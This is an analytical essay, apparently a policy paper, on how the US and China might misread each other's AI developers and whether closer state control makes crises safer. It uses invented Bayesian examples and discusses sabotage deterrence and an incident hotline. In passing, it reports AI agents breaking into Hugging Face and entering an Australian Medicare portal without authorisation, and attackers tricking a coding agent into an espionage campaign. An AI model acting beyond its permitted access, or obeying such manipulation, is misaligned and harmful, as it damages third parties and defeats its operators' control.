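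The CIA has warned its own analysts about the bias toward seeing events as planned. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collects articles he wrote for them between 1978 and 1986. One chapter, the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), points out that analysts know how often accidents, blunders and badly executed orders shape events. But they have to tell a coherent story, and a deliberate plan makes a better one than a blunder. Evidence of a blunder usually comes out only years later, in memoirs and released documents.

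The same chapter describes a related habit of assuming that big effects must have big causes. If an AI agent breaks into a ministry's network, a misconfigured test in another country seems too small a cause.

Centralization bias can also make ordinary confusion look like deceit. In September, President Trump ruled out putting the brakes on AI while OpenAI's training pause was in effect. A foreign analyst who assumed that Trump and OpenAI were following one plan would have had to conclude that one of them was lying.

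### Organisations and their routines

Much of the theory behind the opposite view comes from work on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Allison (1969) contrasted three ways of explaining what a government does. An analyst can treat the government as a single person choosing the best means to an end, as a collection of organisations that each follow their own procedures, or as a group of officials whose bargaining produces a result that none of them quite wanted.

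The Soviet missile sites in Cuba show the difference between reading an action as one planner's decision and reading it as organisational routine. Soviet crews built the sites much as they built them at home and at first did little to hide them, so American analysts recognised them from the air. The crews' usual procedures would explain this, whereas anyone who assumes a single planner in Moscow has to explain why he wanted the Americans to find the missiles.

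During the same crisis, a routine flight nearly caused a disaster. On 27 October an American U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew over Soviet territory, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Nobody in Washington had meant the flight as a signal, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to President Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

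Many of a developer's actions are routine. A large training run starts when chips become available, a release follows a marketing calendar, and automated tests run overnight. The people involved may never have considered how a foreign ministry would interpret these actions.

Governments also behave less consistently than outsiders imagine. The Cairo Review reports that the US Commerce Department published a web page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined its voluntary testing arrangement, then soon took it down. The article attributes the removal to the sensitivity of the subject and to debates over how to proceed. A Chinese analyst who noticed the page was gone might think that Washington had decided to hide its links with the companies.

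The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison's approach lets leaders escape blame for things they could have controlled. A president appoints the heads of agencies and can change a procedure if he cares enough about it. *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow's book on the crisis, opens with a similar caution from Alexis de Tocqueville. He observed that people living among disconnected daily events attribute everything to particular incidents, while outsiders look for general causes, and he presumed that both were wrong. American officials who know how disorganised Washington is may therefore be too quick to expect foreigners to accept an accident as the explanation.

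### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a state has promised a rival that its developers will pause, and the rival then finds that one developer's training run is continuing. The rival considers three explanations:

- The state is cheating.
- The state is sincere but cannot control its developers.
- The state is sincere and can control them.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an official in the rival state starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the company's government is cheating, a 30% chance that it lacks control of the company, and a 50% chance that it is sincere and in control. He thinks there is a 90% chance that the run would continue if the government is cheating, 60% if it lacks control, and 5% if it is sincere and in control. He holds these views before the discovery.

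The last figure is above zero because the state might think this run was exempt. In the first 18 months of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both wanted to limit their bombing. Jervis cites a study which found that each side wrongly assumed the other could easily see its limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam.

The official updates his beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. He multiplies his starting belief in each explanation by the chance that the run would continue if that explanation were true. He then divides each result by the sum of the three results. For cheating, he divides 18% by 38.5% and gets 47%.

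A second official has the same information but finds it hard to believe that a government could fail to control its own companies. She gives inability only 10% and scales the other two explanations up in proportion, to 25.7% and 64.3%. (The figures are rounded.)

| Explanation | First official | Belief afterwards | Second official | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheating** | 20% × 90% = 18% | **47%** | 25.7% × 90% = 23.1% | **72%** |
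| **Sincere, cannot control** | 30% × 60% = 18% | 47% | 10% × 60% = 6% | 19% |
| **Sincere, can control** | 50% × 5% = 2.5% | 6% | 64.3% × 5% = 3.2% | 10% |
| **Total** | 38.5% | 100% | 32.4% | 100% |

Suppose the rival government sabotages the data centre whenever it thinks cheating is more than 60% likely. It then holds off if it follows the first official's advice and attacks if it follows the second's. Both officials saw the same run and started out thinking the other government was two and a half times as likely to be sincere and in control as to be cheating. They disagreed only about how often governments lack control. If the first official's 30% was a fair estimate and the second's 10% came from centralization bias, that bias alone caused the attack.

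The switch happens when the starting belief in inability falls below about 18%. It also doesn't depend much on the scaling. If the second official had left cheating at 20% and moved all the remaining belief to "sincere, can control", she would still have ended up at 65%.

The 60% threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a needless attack would be one and a half times as bad for the rival as letting a cheat go ahead, the rival should attack only if the probability of cheating is above 60%, because 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. If letting a cheat go ahead would be twice as bad as a needless attack, the threshold falls to one in three, and even the first official would recommend attacking. Jervis similarly argued that a government may do well to treat doubtful behaviour as hostile if misplaced trust would do it great harm. The threshold should reflect that caution, and an official who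 also raises the estimated probability of cheating to be on the safe side counts the same danger twice.

The example assumes that the rival cares whether the state is cheating. If the rival only wants the run stopped, the two officials hardly disagree, because the first puts the chance that the state is either cheating or unable to keep its promise at 94% and the second at 90%. They would still recommend different remedies. A rival that suspects the state lacks control could share what it knows about the run and give the other government a few days to act, but it would see little point in doing this if it suspected cheating.

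### Reading a halt

A halt in a company's work is just as ambiguous. The government may have ordered it, the company may have chosen it, or it may be cover for moving the work to a secret project. If the government ordered the halt, a rival learns that the government can control its developers and wants restraint, at least for now, but if the company chose it, the rival learns almost nothing about the government.

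Suppose a Chinese official considers three explanations for a developer's halt: the government ordered it and inspected the site (15%), the company chose it (75%), or it is cover for a secret project (10%). Satellite images then show that the developer's data centre is still drawing full power. He thinks the chance of this is 10% under the first explanation, 50% under the second and 90% under the third. By the same method, his belief in a secret project rises from 10% to 19%. If he had started with a voluntary halt at only 25%, and scaled up the other two explanations in proportion, his belief in a secret project would have risen from 30% to 61%.

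Full power use is weak evidence that a company is still doing a particular kind of work, because a company that stops usually has other uses for its chips. When Anthropic put off its next pre-training run in November, smaller research continued. Jervis's last hypothesis is that people often take a fact as proof of their theory without noticing that it fits other theories equally well.

Officials can also misread a halt by wrongly crediting their own government for it. Jervis found that a government tends to overestimate its influence on others when they do what it wants. If an American developer stopped because of a security fault soon after Beijing had demanded restraint, Chinese leaders might conclude that pressure works on Washington. They could then press harder, and when the developer repaired the fault and restarted, they might think that Washington had broken a promise.

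OpenAI's September pause came in the same month as Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, so an observer could easily have connected the two. Nothing public suggests that anyone in Beijing did, but a developer's blog post about a configuration error would probably not have changed the mind of an official who had.

### Chinese readings of American developers

Direct public evidence of how Chinese officials read American developers is thin, and much of what is available in English comes through Western researchers.

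The most specific finding concerns AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Xiao (2025) as finding that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. In Xiao's interpretation, they saw private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities".

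AlphaGo played a board game, and DeepMind, which built it, was based in London and belonged to an American company. If military researchers nevertheless treated AlphaGo as a measure of American power, they would probably do the same with a model that can break into computers. But the passage that Patell and Guest quote is about researchers, who may see a foreign threat differently from the leaders they serve. A rival government could also believe that a state can draw on a company's technology without believing that the state directs the company.

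The main account of the events of 2026 comes from a Western analyst in The Cairo Review, who objects that Anthropic combines two separate claims: that advanced AI needs strong safety rules, and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. The more dangerous the company says AI is, the stronger the case becomes for keeping it from China, and the more reason Beijing has to see American developers as part of a national security project. The analyst expects Beijing to treat ties between developers and government as "evidence of containment" if Washington treats AI only as an asset to deny to China. This is a prediction about Chinese officials, not a report of what they have said.

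Each of the three best-known episodes supports more than one reading.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. A Chinese official could take this as good evidence that American companies can defy the military. He could also correctly note that the dispute was about the terms on which Claude would serve the armed forces, and that Claude was already running in their classified systems.

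If reports that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's model Mythos are right, a suspicious Chinese official would be correct to connect the model with American intelligence work against China. Diplomats may also misjudge such suspicions when they don't know what their own intelligence agencies are doing. Jervis cites an observation from the Cold War that American officials who knew about secret spy flights over the Soviet Union understood some Soviet behaviour better than those who did not. Similarly, an American diplomat who had heard nothing about Mythos might dismiss a Chinese complaint about it as paranoia.

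The Commerce Department's June order, sent by letter, led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide at once, which looks like strong evidence of government control. The order also fits the idea of containment, because it applied specifically to foreigners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper by two British academics, concluded from such actions that governments have shown "both the legal power and the political will" to decide which countries may use these models. In fact the legal basis was doubtful, and officials seem to have improvised. If informed observers in an allied country got the impression that the government was firmly in charge, Chinese officials could easily have done so too.

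Which Americans a foreign government listens to also matters. In 1918 Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was ready to send troops to Siberia without American consent. Part of the reason, according to Jervis, was that their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, who belonged to the minority that favoured this. A Chinese official today would hear different messages from two American executives, neither of whom speaks for the American government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that China must not build powerful AI first, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI says that the United States could use its lead to build a worldwide system of AI governance that might include China.

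### American readings of Chinese developers

American analysts often describe Chinese companies as parts of a single national effort. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that Beijing's interest in AI goes beyond practical applications. In its account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

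This may be a fair account of what Chinese planners want, but it describes the companies' behavior less well, because they also compete with one another for customers, engineers and chips. State investors in private Chinese AI companies often hold too few shares to control them, and local governments frequently rely on subsidies rather than orders. The Cairo Review calls the common assumption in Washington that Beijing could take over its developers overnight "both partly true and mostly misleading".

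DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model surprised American investors in early 2025, attracted particular suspicion. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot China's AI Ambitions* reports online speculation that the company had state support, and notes that it is based in a heavily subsidised technology district in Hangzhou. It also says that outsiders had recognised DeepSeek's growing abilities well before that model appeared, which makes secret state help less necessary to explain the model. The company's location is weak evidence of such help, since many other companies are based in the same district.

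According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the Chinese armed forces. This shows that private ownership doesn't keep a Chinese company's technology away from the military. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor can build on them without asking DeepSeek. The contracts are therefore much better evidence of what the military wants than of whether DeepSeek takes orders.

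Beijing has a strategy of encouraging the armed forces and state-owned arms companies to cooperate more closely with civilian firms, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou describe in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. An American official who suspects a link between a Chinese developer and the military can therefore cite stated policy in support. But a government with complete control over its companies would have less need for a strategy to encourage cooperation.

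Americans have accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation. A company that trails its competitors has a commercial reason to do this, with or without encouragement from the state, so proof of copying would not show who decided on it. An American official who regards it as a state campaign might respond with sanctions against China, while one who regards it as commercial cheating might only close the accounts involved and sue.

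The evidence of state involvement is stronger in another case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations in which attackers had tricked its coding agent into doing most of the work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the campaign "was attributed with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's announcement in November was unusual because it publicly linked a foreign state to an attack that had used the company's own product. Some targets were government agencies. If one of them had recognised the software before anyone identified the attackers, it could have blamed the United States.

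### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had ordered it to. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

Australia is an American ally and shares intelligence with the United States, so it had good reasons to accept that this was an accident. A hostile government would have had fewer reasons to accept it, for example if the portal had belonged to China's health insurance system and Chinese technicians had traced the visit to OpenAI.

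| What China would know | How it could look deliberate | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **The target held health records** | Such records help spies to identify and pressure officials | The agent went wherever it could get in |
| **OpenAI does work for the US military** | The company was carrying out a government task | It has many other customers and projects |
| **Nobody warned China for ten weeks** | The Americans were hiding the operation | OpenAI noticed late, or was still investigating |
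| **The traffic led back to OpenAI** | The Americans did not care who noticed | A spy agency would normally hide its tracks |

The suspicion about health records would have some basis. In 2015 the American health insurer Anthem disclosed that hackers had taken data on nearly 80 million people. US prosecutors later charged members of a hacking group based in China. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government, but many Americans suspected Chinese intelligence.

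A Chinese analyst who examined the same computer logs in June and in September should have found an accident much easier to believe in September. In June, hardly anyone outside the companies had reason to think that an AI agent might break into a stranger's computers by itself. By September, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic had reported three break-ins of its own. Hugging Face is an American company, so a secret American plan is an unlikely explanation for that attack.

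The delay could also have made an honest American denial look like a lie. If China had found the intrusion in June and asked Washington about it, American officials would have checked with their agencies, found no such operation, and said so. In September OpenAI would have confirmed that its agent was responsible. Chinese officials who assumed that the company and the government worked together would then almost certainly have concluded that Washington had known all along.

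A long delay in disclosing a break-in is weak evidence of a plot. Google took months to disclose its break-ins, and companies have ordinary reasons to be slow, including embarrassment and legal advice.

How a company explains such an incident would also affect whether a rival government believes the company. Much press coverage of the Hugging Face attack said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this draws attention away from the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. They argue that the models followed instructions to find a way through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced any limits.

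That description may understate how surprising the agents' behaviour was, since nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. But in a crisis it would be more useful to a government than the claim that a machine misbehaved, which a foreign official cannot check. If OpenAI handed over the agent's instructions, the test settings and the time of each connection, Chinese technicians could compare them with their own logs, though they might still suspect a forgery.

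### When the suspicion is reasonable

A Chinese official could argue that suspicion of American developers is based on evidence rather than bias. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other American companies. In 2026 the White House reportedly began deciding which customers could use the most advanced models. An American official could answer that China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work.

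This reply is largely right. If American developers act without their government's approval only one time in ten, 72% was the correct answer in the worked example and the first official was naive. Whether an estimate is biased depends on the evidence behind it, so two officials can reach the same low number when only one of them is biased.

One test of a rival government's estimate is whether it changes when new evidence comes in. Suppose a Chinese official begins 2026 thinking there is a 10% chance that Washington cannot control its developers, or odds of 1 to 9. He judges that a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic is six times as likely if Washington lacks control. His odds should rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. In June he sees the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 and judges that this is four times as likely if Washington has control. His odds should then fall to 6 to 36,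 or 14%.

These multipliers are also invented, but they show how a careful official could end the year almost as suspicious as he began it. An official who dismissed the Pentagon dispute as theatre would have reached a similar number for a much worse reason, and no later dispute would have changed his mind either.

Even the careful official would be wrong to apply his 14% to a promised pause in training. A developer's close ties to Washington are better evidence that Washington controls who may use a model than that it controls whether the developer trains the next one. To judge control over training, he would have to ask whether Washington had ever forced a developer to stop a training run, and by November 2026 there was no public sign that it had.

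## Whether closer state control makes a crisis safer

If Beijing knew that Washington could force American developers to stop training, it could place more trust in an American promise to pause. But Washington would find it harder to say that a company had acted on its own. Whether closer control makes a crisis safer depends mostly on which of these effects is larger.

Closer control here means that officials can decide whether a developer trains or releases a model, and can enforce the decision. They might get that power without owning any part of the developer, either from a statute that lets them order a halt or through soft nationalization.

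### The argument for control

The argument that control makes a crisis safer has five premises:

1. A rival that fears an American model will hold off only if it gets a promise about what American developers will do next.
2. The promise reassures the rival only if the government that makes it can keep it.
3. The US government cannot at present make developers keep a promise about training.
4. Closer control would let it do so.
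5. The rival would recognise that the government had this control.

The claim that Washington can't bind its developers is well supported for training, since no statute plainly lets a president halt a training run. It is less clear that a rival needs a promise, because Beijing might accept something it can check without trusting anyone, such as a fall in a data centre's power use. Power use is weak evidence of what the chips are doing, however.

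Even with the legal power to halt training, officials can stop only the runs they know about. Control doesn't make a government more honest, either. Officials who can stop a run can also tell the developer to continue it in secret, so a rival that doubts Washington's intentions might worry more about a developer that takes government orders than about one that doesn't.

### The argument against control

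Opponents of closer control can accept that it would make promises easier to keep. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A rival would notice closer control.
2. It would then read commercial work as part of a state programme, perhaps a weapons programme.
3. It would hold the government responsible for a company's mistakes.
4. Neither government could blame the company any longer, and blaming the company gives both of them a way to step back.
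5. Together these effects would add more danger than better promises removed.

Supporters and opponents of closer control can both accept the first point, because control that the rival doesn't notice can't reassure it either. The prediction about weapons programmes is plausible, but the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo suggests that some of the predicted damage has already happened. If Beijing already assumes that Washington controls the developers, Washington suffers the drawbacks of control without the benefits, and has less to lose by taking control.

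Closer state control would not by itself make a company's error legally an act of the state, but a frightened rival state may respond before working out who is legally responsible.

The U-2 incident of 1960 gives some support to the point about excuses. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The US government claimed it was a weather flight, until Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. Khrushchev then said he was willing to believe that President Eisenhower had not known about the flight, which would have let both leaders go ahead with a summit in Paris. Eisenhower took responsibility instead, partly because denying knowledge would have meant admitting that he did not run his own government. The summit collapsed within days.

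Eisenhower could have blamed subordinates for the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, but the excuse would have been false because he had approved them. Keeping AI companies at arm's length in order to have someone to blame creates the same problem, because the more useful the excuse is, the more reason a dishonest government has to arrange for it. A government with full control can also still plead an accident, since armies sometimes lose track of their own aircraft even though generals have authority over the pilots.

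### Fewer alarms, each more dangerous

The invented example of the promised pause shows how both arguments can be right. The rival state's official initially saw a 20% chance that the other government was cheating, a 30% chance that it was sincere but lacked control, and a 50% chance that it was sincere and in control. On those figures, a developer's run continued in 38.5% of cases, and discovering such a run raised the official's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to 47%.

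Now suppose every sincere government can control its developers. The 30% that were sincere but lacked control join those that had it, so 20% of governments are cheating and 80% are sincere and in control. Runs continue in 90% of the cheating cases and, because of exemptions and misunderstandings, in 5% of the others. Continued runs therefore occur in 18% plus 4%, or 22%, of all cases. Since 18 ÷ 22 is 0.82, an official who discovers a continued run is now 82% confident that the other government is cheating.

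| Per 1,000 promises to pause | Some governments lack control | Every sincere government has control |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs that continue** | 385 | 220 |
| **Of these, under a cheating government** | 180 (47%) | 180 (82%) |
| **Attacks, if the rival attacks above 60% confidence** | None | 220, of which 40 hit a sincere government |
| **Attacks, if the rival attacks above 33% confidence** | 385, of which 205 hit a sincere government | 220, of which 40 hit a sincere government |

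Closer state control removes the 180 runs that used to continue because a sincere government could not stop them, though it adds 15 exempt runs because more governments are now in the group that has them. But those 180 runs also gave the rival a reason to hesitate, since a sincere government might be behind a run that continued. Without them, a rival that saw a run continue would assume the government was insincere and respond without checking first, and that assumption would usually be right.

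So the effect of control depends on how ready the rival is to attack. A rival that attacks at 33% confidence attacks far less often when governments have control, and makes fewer mistakes. A rival that waits for 60% goes from never attacking to attacking every time. If it waits for 90%, it never attacks either way. (The table counts only attacks. A rival that holds off also lets 180 cheats go ahead, and would regard that as a cost of its patience.)

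The example holds the starting chance of cheating at 20%, which may understate the case for state control, since a government that can no longer blame its companies might cheat less. But that chance would have to fall below 8% to bring the rival's confidence back under 60%.

Partial control also has a smaller effect than full control. If the share of governments that lack control fell from 30% to 15%, with cheating still at 20%, runs would continue in about 30% of cases and the rival's confidence would be just under 60%. On these numbers, control could increase a fair amount before the patient rival started to attack. Nobody knows the real numbers, including the real threshold for attack.

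### Whom a threat of sabotage deters

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and that expecting sabotage should discourage such bids and could make for stability. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The means range from spying and cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

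They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond. On that point they agree with the opponents of state control.

A threat deters only if the person making the decision hears it, expects to suffer if it is carried out, and can act differently. A president who runs a national AI project meets all three conditions, but it's less clear that a developer's chief executive does. Beijing would probably send its threat privately to the White House, and the chief executive might never learn of it.

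The White House would also weigh a threat of sabotage differently from a developer. Suppose a developer expects to gain $10 billion by finishing a run, and sabotage would cost it only $2 billion because a cloud provider owns the data centre. The developer should continue unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 83% (10 ÷ 12). If the White House also valued the finished run at $10 billion, but valued the damage from a confrontation with China at $1 trillion, it should stop the run once that chance passed about 1%. A threat that would easily deter a government may therefore fail to deter a company, because other people would bear most of the damage.

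Secret sabotage can delay a training run, but it doesn't deter the next one. If the engineers mistake the sabotage for a bug, they will fix what they think is wrong and try again. To deter them, the rival state has to let someone know what it did, and then it has a public dispute with the American government over private property on American soil.

Defenders of the strategy can answer that the threat of sabotage doesn't have to frighten executives directly. Officials can put pressure on the company in response, and so can lenders, insurers and cloud providers who don't want to lose a building. This is reasonable, but pressure from officials assumes some of the control that Washington now lacks. Sabotage could also work by destroying its target, whoever made the decision, but that would be prevention rather than deterrence, and it would require the attack that the strategy is supposed to avoid.

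Other critics doubt the nuclear comparison itself, as RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr did soon after the paper appeared. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that threatens sabotage has to judge, often on poor information, when a training run has gone too far.

In a reply to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. If that is true, threats may be the best option left.

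### Whether a government's restraint binds its companies

Patell and Guest think that trust deserves more attention. They want the United States to show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to. The aim is to benefit the United States itself by making other countries less tempted to take preventive action.

A rival may be unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether Washington would abuse it. If, to use invented figures, the rival puts the probabilities at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, it sees a 10% chance of suffering such abuse. Measures that halved only the last probability would cut that chance to 5%, which might be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

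Patell and Guest acknowledge two difficulties. Costs that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

These difficulties rule out some of the usual ways to show good faith. A state can normally prove its sincerity by spending money that an insincere state would not spend. But here an aggressive state gains more from a few quiet years than a restrained one does, so it would spend the money too. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word works better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a third country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host may seize or destroy them if the United States attacks.

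One objection to relying on an American promise of military restraint is that companies, not the government, build the AI. A reply is that the military would carry out any attack, and that the government could buy what it needs from companies or grow closer to them. This is a good answer if the rival fears an American attack. It is weaker if the rival fears that a developer will publish the weights of a dangerous model or lose control of its own system, because a promise about how the armed forces behave would cover neither.

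The proposed measures also differ a good deal in how much they need from companies:

| Measure | Whose conduct it limits | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Congress gets more say over a first strike** | The president's | Nothing |
| **Agencies adopt strict rules for their own use of AI** | The agencies' | Very little |
| **Developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets a model's behaviour** | The model's, if training works | Adopt the rule and keep it |
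| **Chips sit in a third country as a pledge** | The government's | Move their chips, or sell them to the government |
| **The US assures rivals that it has no secret models** | Everyone's | Disclose every powerful model they keep in-house |

A president could adopt the rules for agencies, and Congress could legislate on first strikes, without controlling any developer. That makes this kind of restraint more practical than a promised pause. But most of the measures that might convince a suspicious rival require more oversight or control of developers. Washington can't truthfully promise that no secret models exist unless it knows what models its companies have. And a company that voluntarily adopted a rule about sovereignty could drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

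Restraint meant to calm people can also alarm them. Patell and Guest suggest more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but admit that new rules for such weapons might make people think the weapons were coming.

The United States and China came close to a commitment of this kind in November. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement would be what Patell and Guest call cheap talk, a statement that a government can make without giving anything up. It also covers only armed forces, so a developer could ignore it without breaking it.

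### Arrangements between full control and none

The US government tried several looser arrangements in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

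On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Force has to report within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

| Arrangement | What it obliges companies to do | What they can still decide alone |
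|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Nothing in law; they promised controls, an auditor and a board committee | Whether to keep the promise, and what to train |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Nothing in law; Anthropic and OpenAI promised access | What to redact, and what to do about the findings |
| **Super Intelligence Force** | No duties announced so far | Training and release |
| **US-China incident channel** | Nothing directly, since only the governments agreed to it | Mostly, when to tell Washington |

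The accord does little to bind developers, but it could still matter in a crisis if Beijing overrates it. A Chinese official who sees the president and six executives sign a document together, and then sees the head of American intelligence take charge of AI policy, has some reason to conclude that the companies now work for the state. The United States would then appear to control the companies without being able to keep a promise, which is the worst combination under either argument.

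The Justice Department has set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, its jobs include coordinating investigations that involve AI, advising on when to prosecute, and serving as the department's main contact with the Force. Its stated purpose is to protect American leadership from misuse by foreign states, criminals and others. Companies may face more subpoenas as a result. Prosecutors must notify the task force of new cases when it asks, but companies do not have to, so it does not give officials early warning of a training run.

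The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed look more useful in a crisis, even though they can't stop anything. In the example with full control, the rival was 82% sure that the government was cheating after it found a continued run. Suppose evaluators then examine the run, and they pass a sincere government's exempt run 90% of the time and a cheating government's run 20% of the time. If the run passes, the rival's confidence that the government is cheating falls to 50%, below the level at which the patient rival attacks.

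This works only if the evaluators have full access and the rival believes them. A Chinese official might put little trust in an American organisation such as METR, so the 20% in the example could easily be much higher. Evaluators from a country that both sides trust would help, but developers already worry about showing their secrets even to Americans.

### The US-China incident channel

If a company causes an incident abroad, its government needs a way to explain it quickly. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for this during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official texts. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council's text used "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits.

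The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what each side would tell the other.

Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it for China. They also lead the trade talks, and China's commerce ministry said they held a first session on AI during the trade consultations of 20 to 23 September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The dialogue is therefore led by two senior officials who know each other. The arrangement also ties AI safety to trade, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department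 restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it an "important pathway" for global governance of AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). A channel for warnings could survive this disagreement more easily than common rules could.

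#### Whether the channel is working

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

His wording suggests that the channel did not exist yet. According to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account of the official text by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, he said that the two countries are creating a direct line so that each can promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

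The Shenzhen summit of 19 November doesn't seem to have changed this. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control. Neither that account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards said that the channel had opened. The governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Until either government announces that the channel is open, it is safest to assume that it isn't.

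#### Who reports a company's incident, and how fast

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Treasury could send a warning only after learning of an incident, normally from the company.

No general federal rule sets a deadline for developers to report a break-in. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. These reports go to state officials, not to the Treasury, and a break-in abroad that injures nobody may not have to be reported.

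A reporting deadline also starts only when the company notices the incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. California allows 15 days, so a report could have reached officials as late as 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack ended. Even if OpenAI had told Washington within a day, and Washington had warned the victim's government the same day, the warning would have come eight days after the attack ended.

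Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. A Chinese victim might also notice an intrusion before the developer responsible did. Its government would want to ask whether the intrusion came from an American company, and someone in Washington would need to be able to ask every developer within hours. Bessent described a line for reporting one's own incidents, which doesn't obviously cover questions about unexplained incidents.

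Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called a US-China hotline a possible step in the right direction, but wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an incident was not a deliberate attack. A hotline also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

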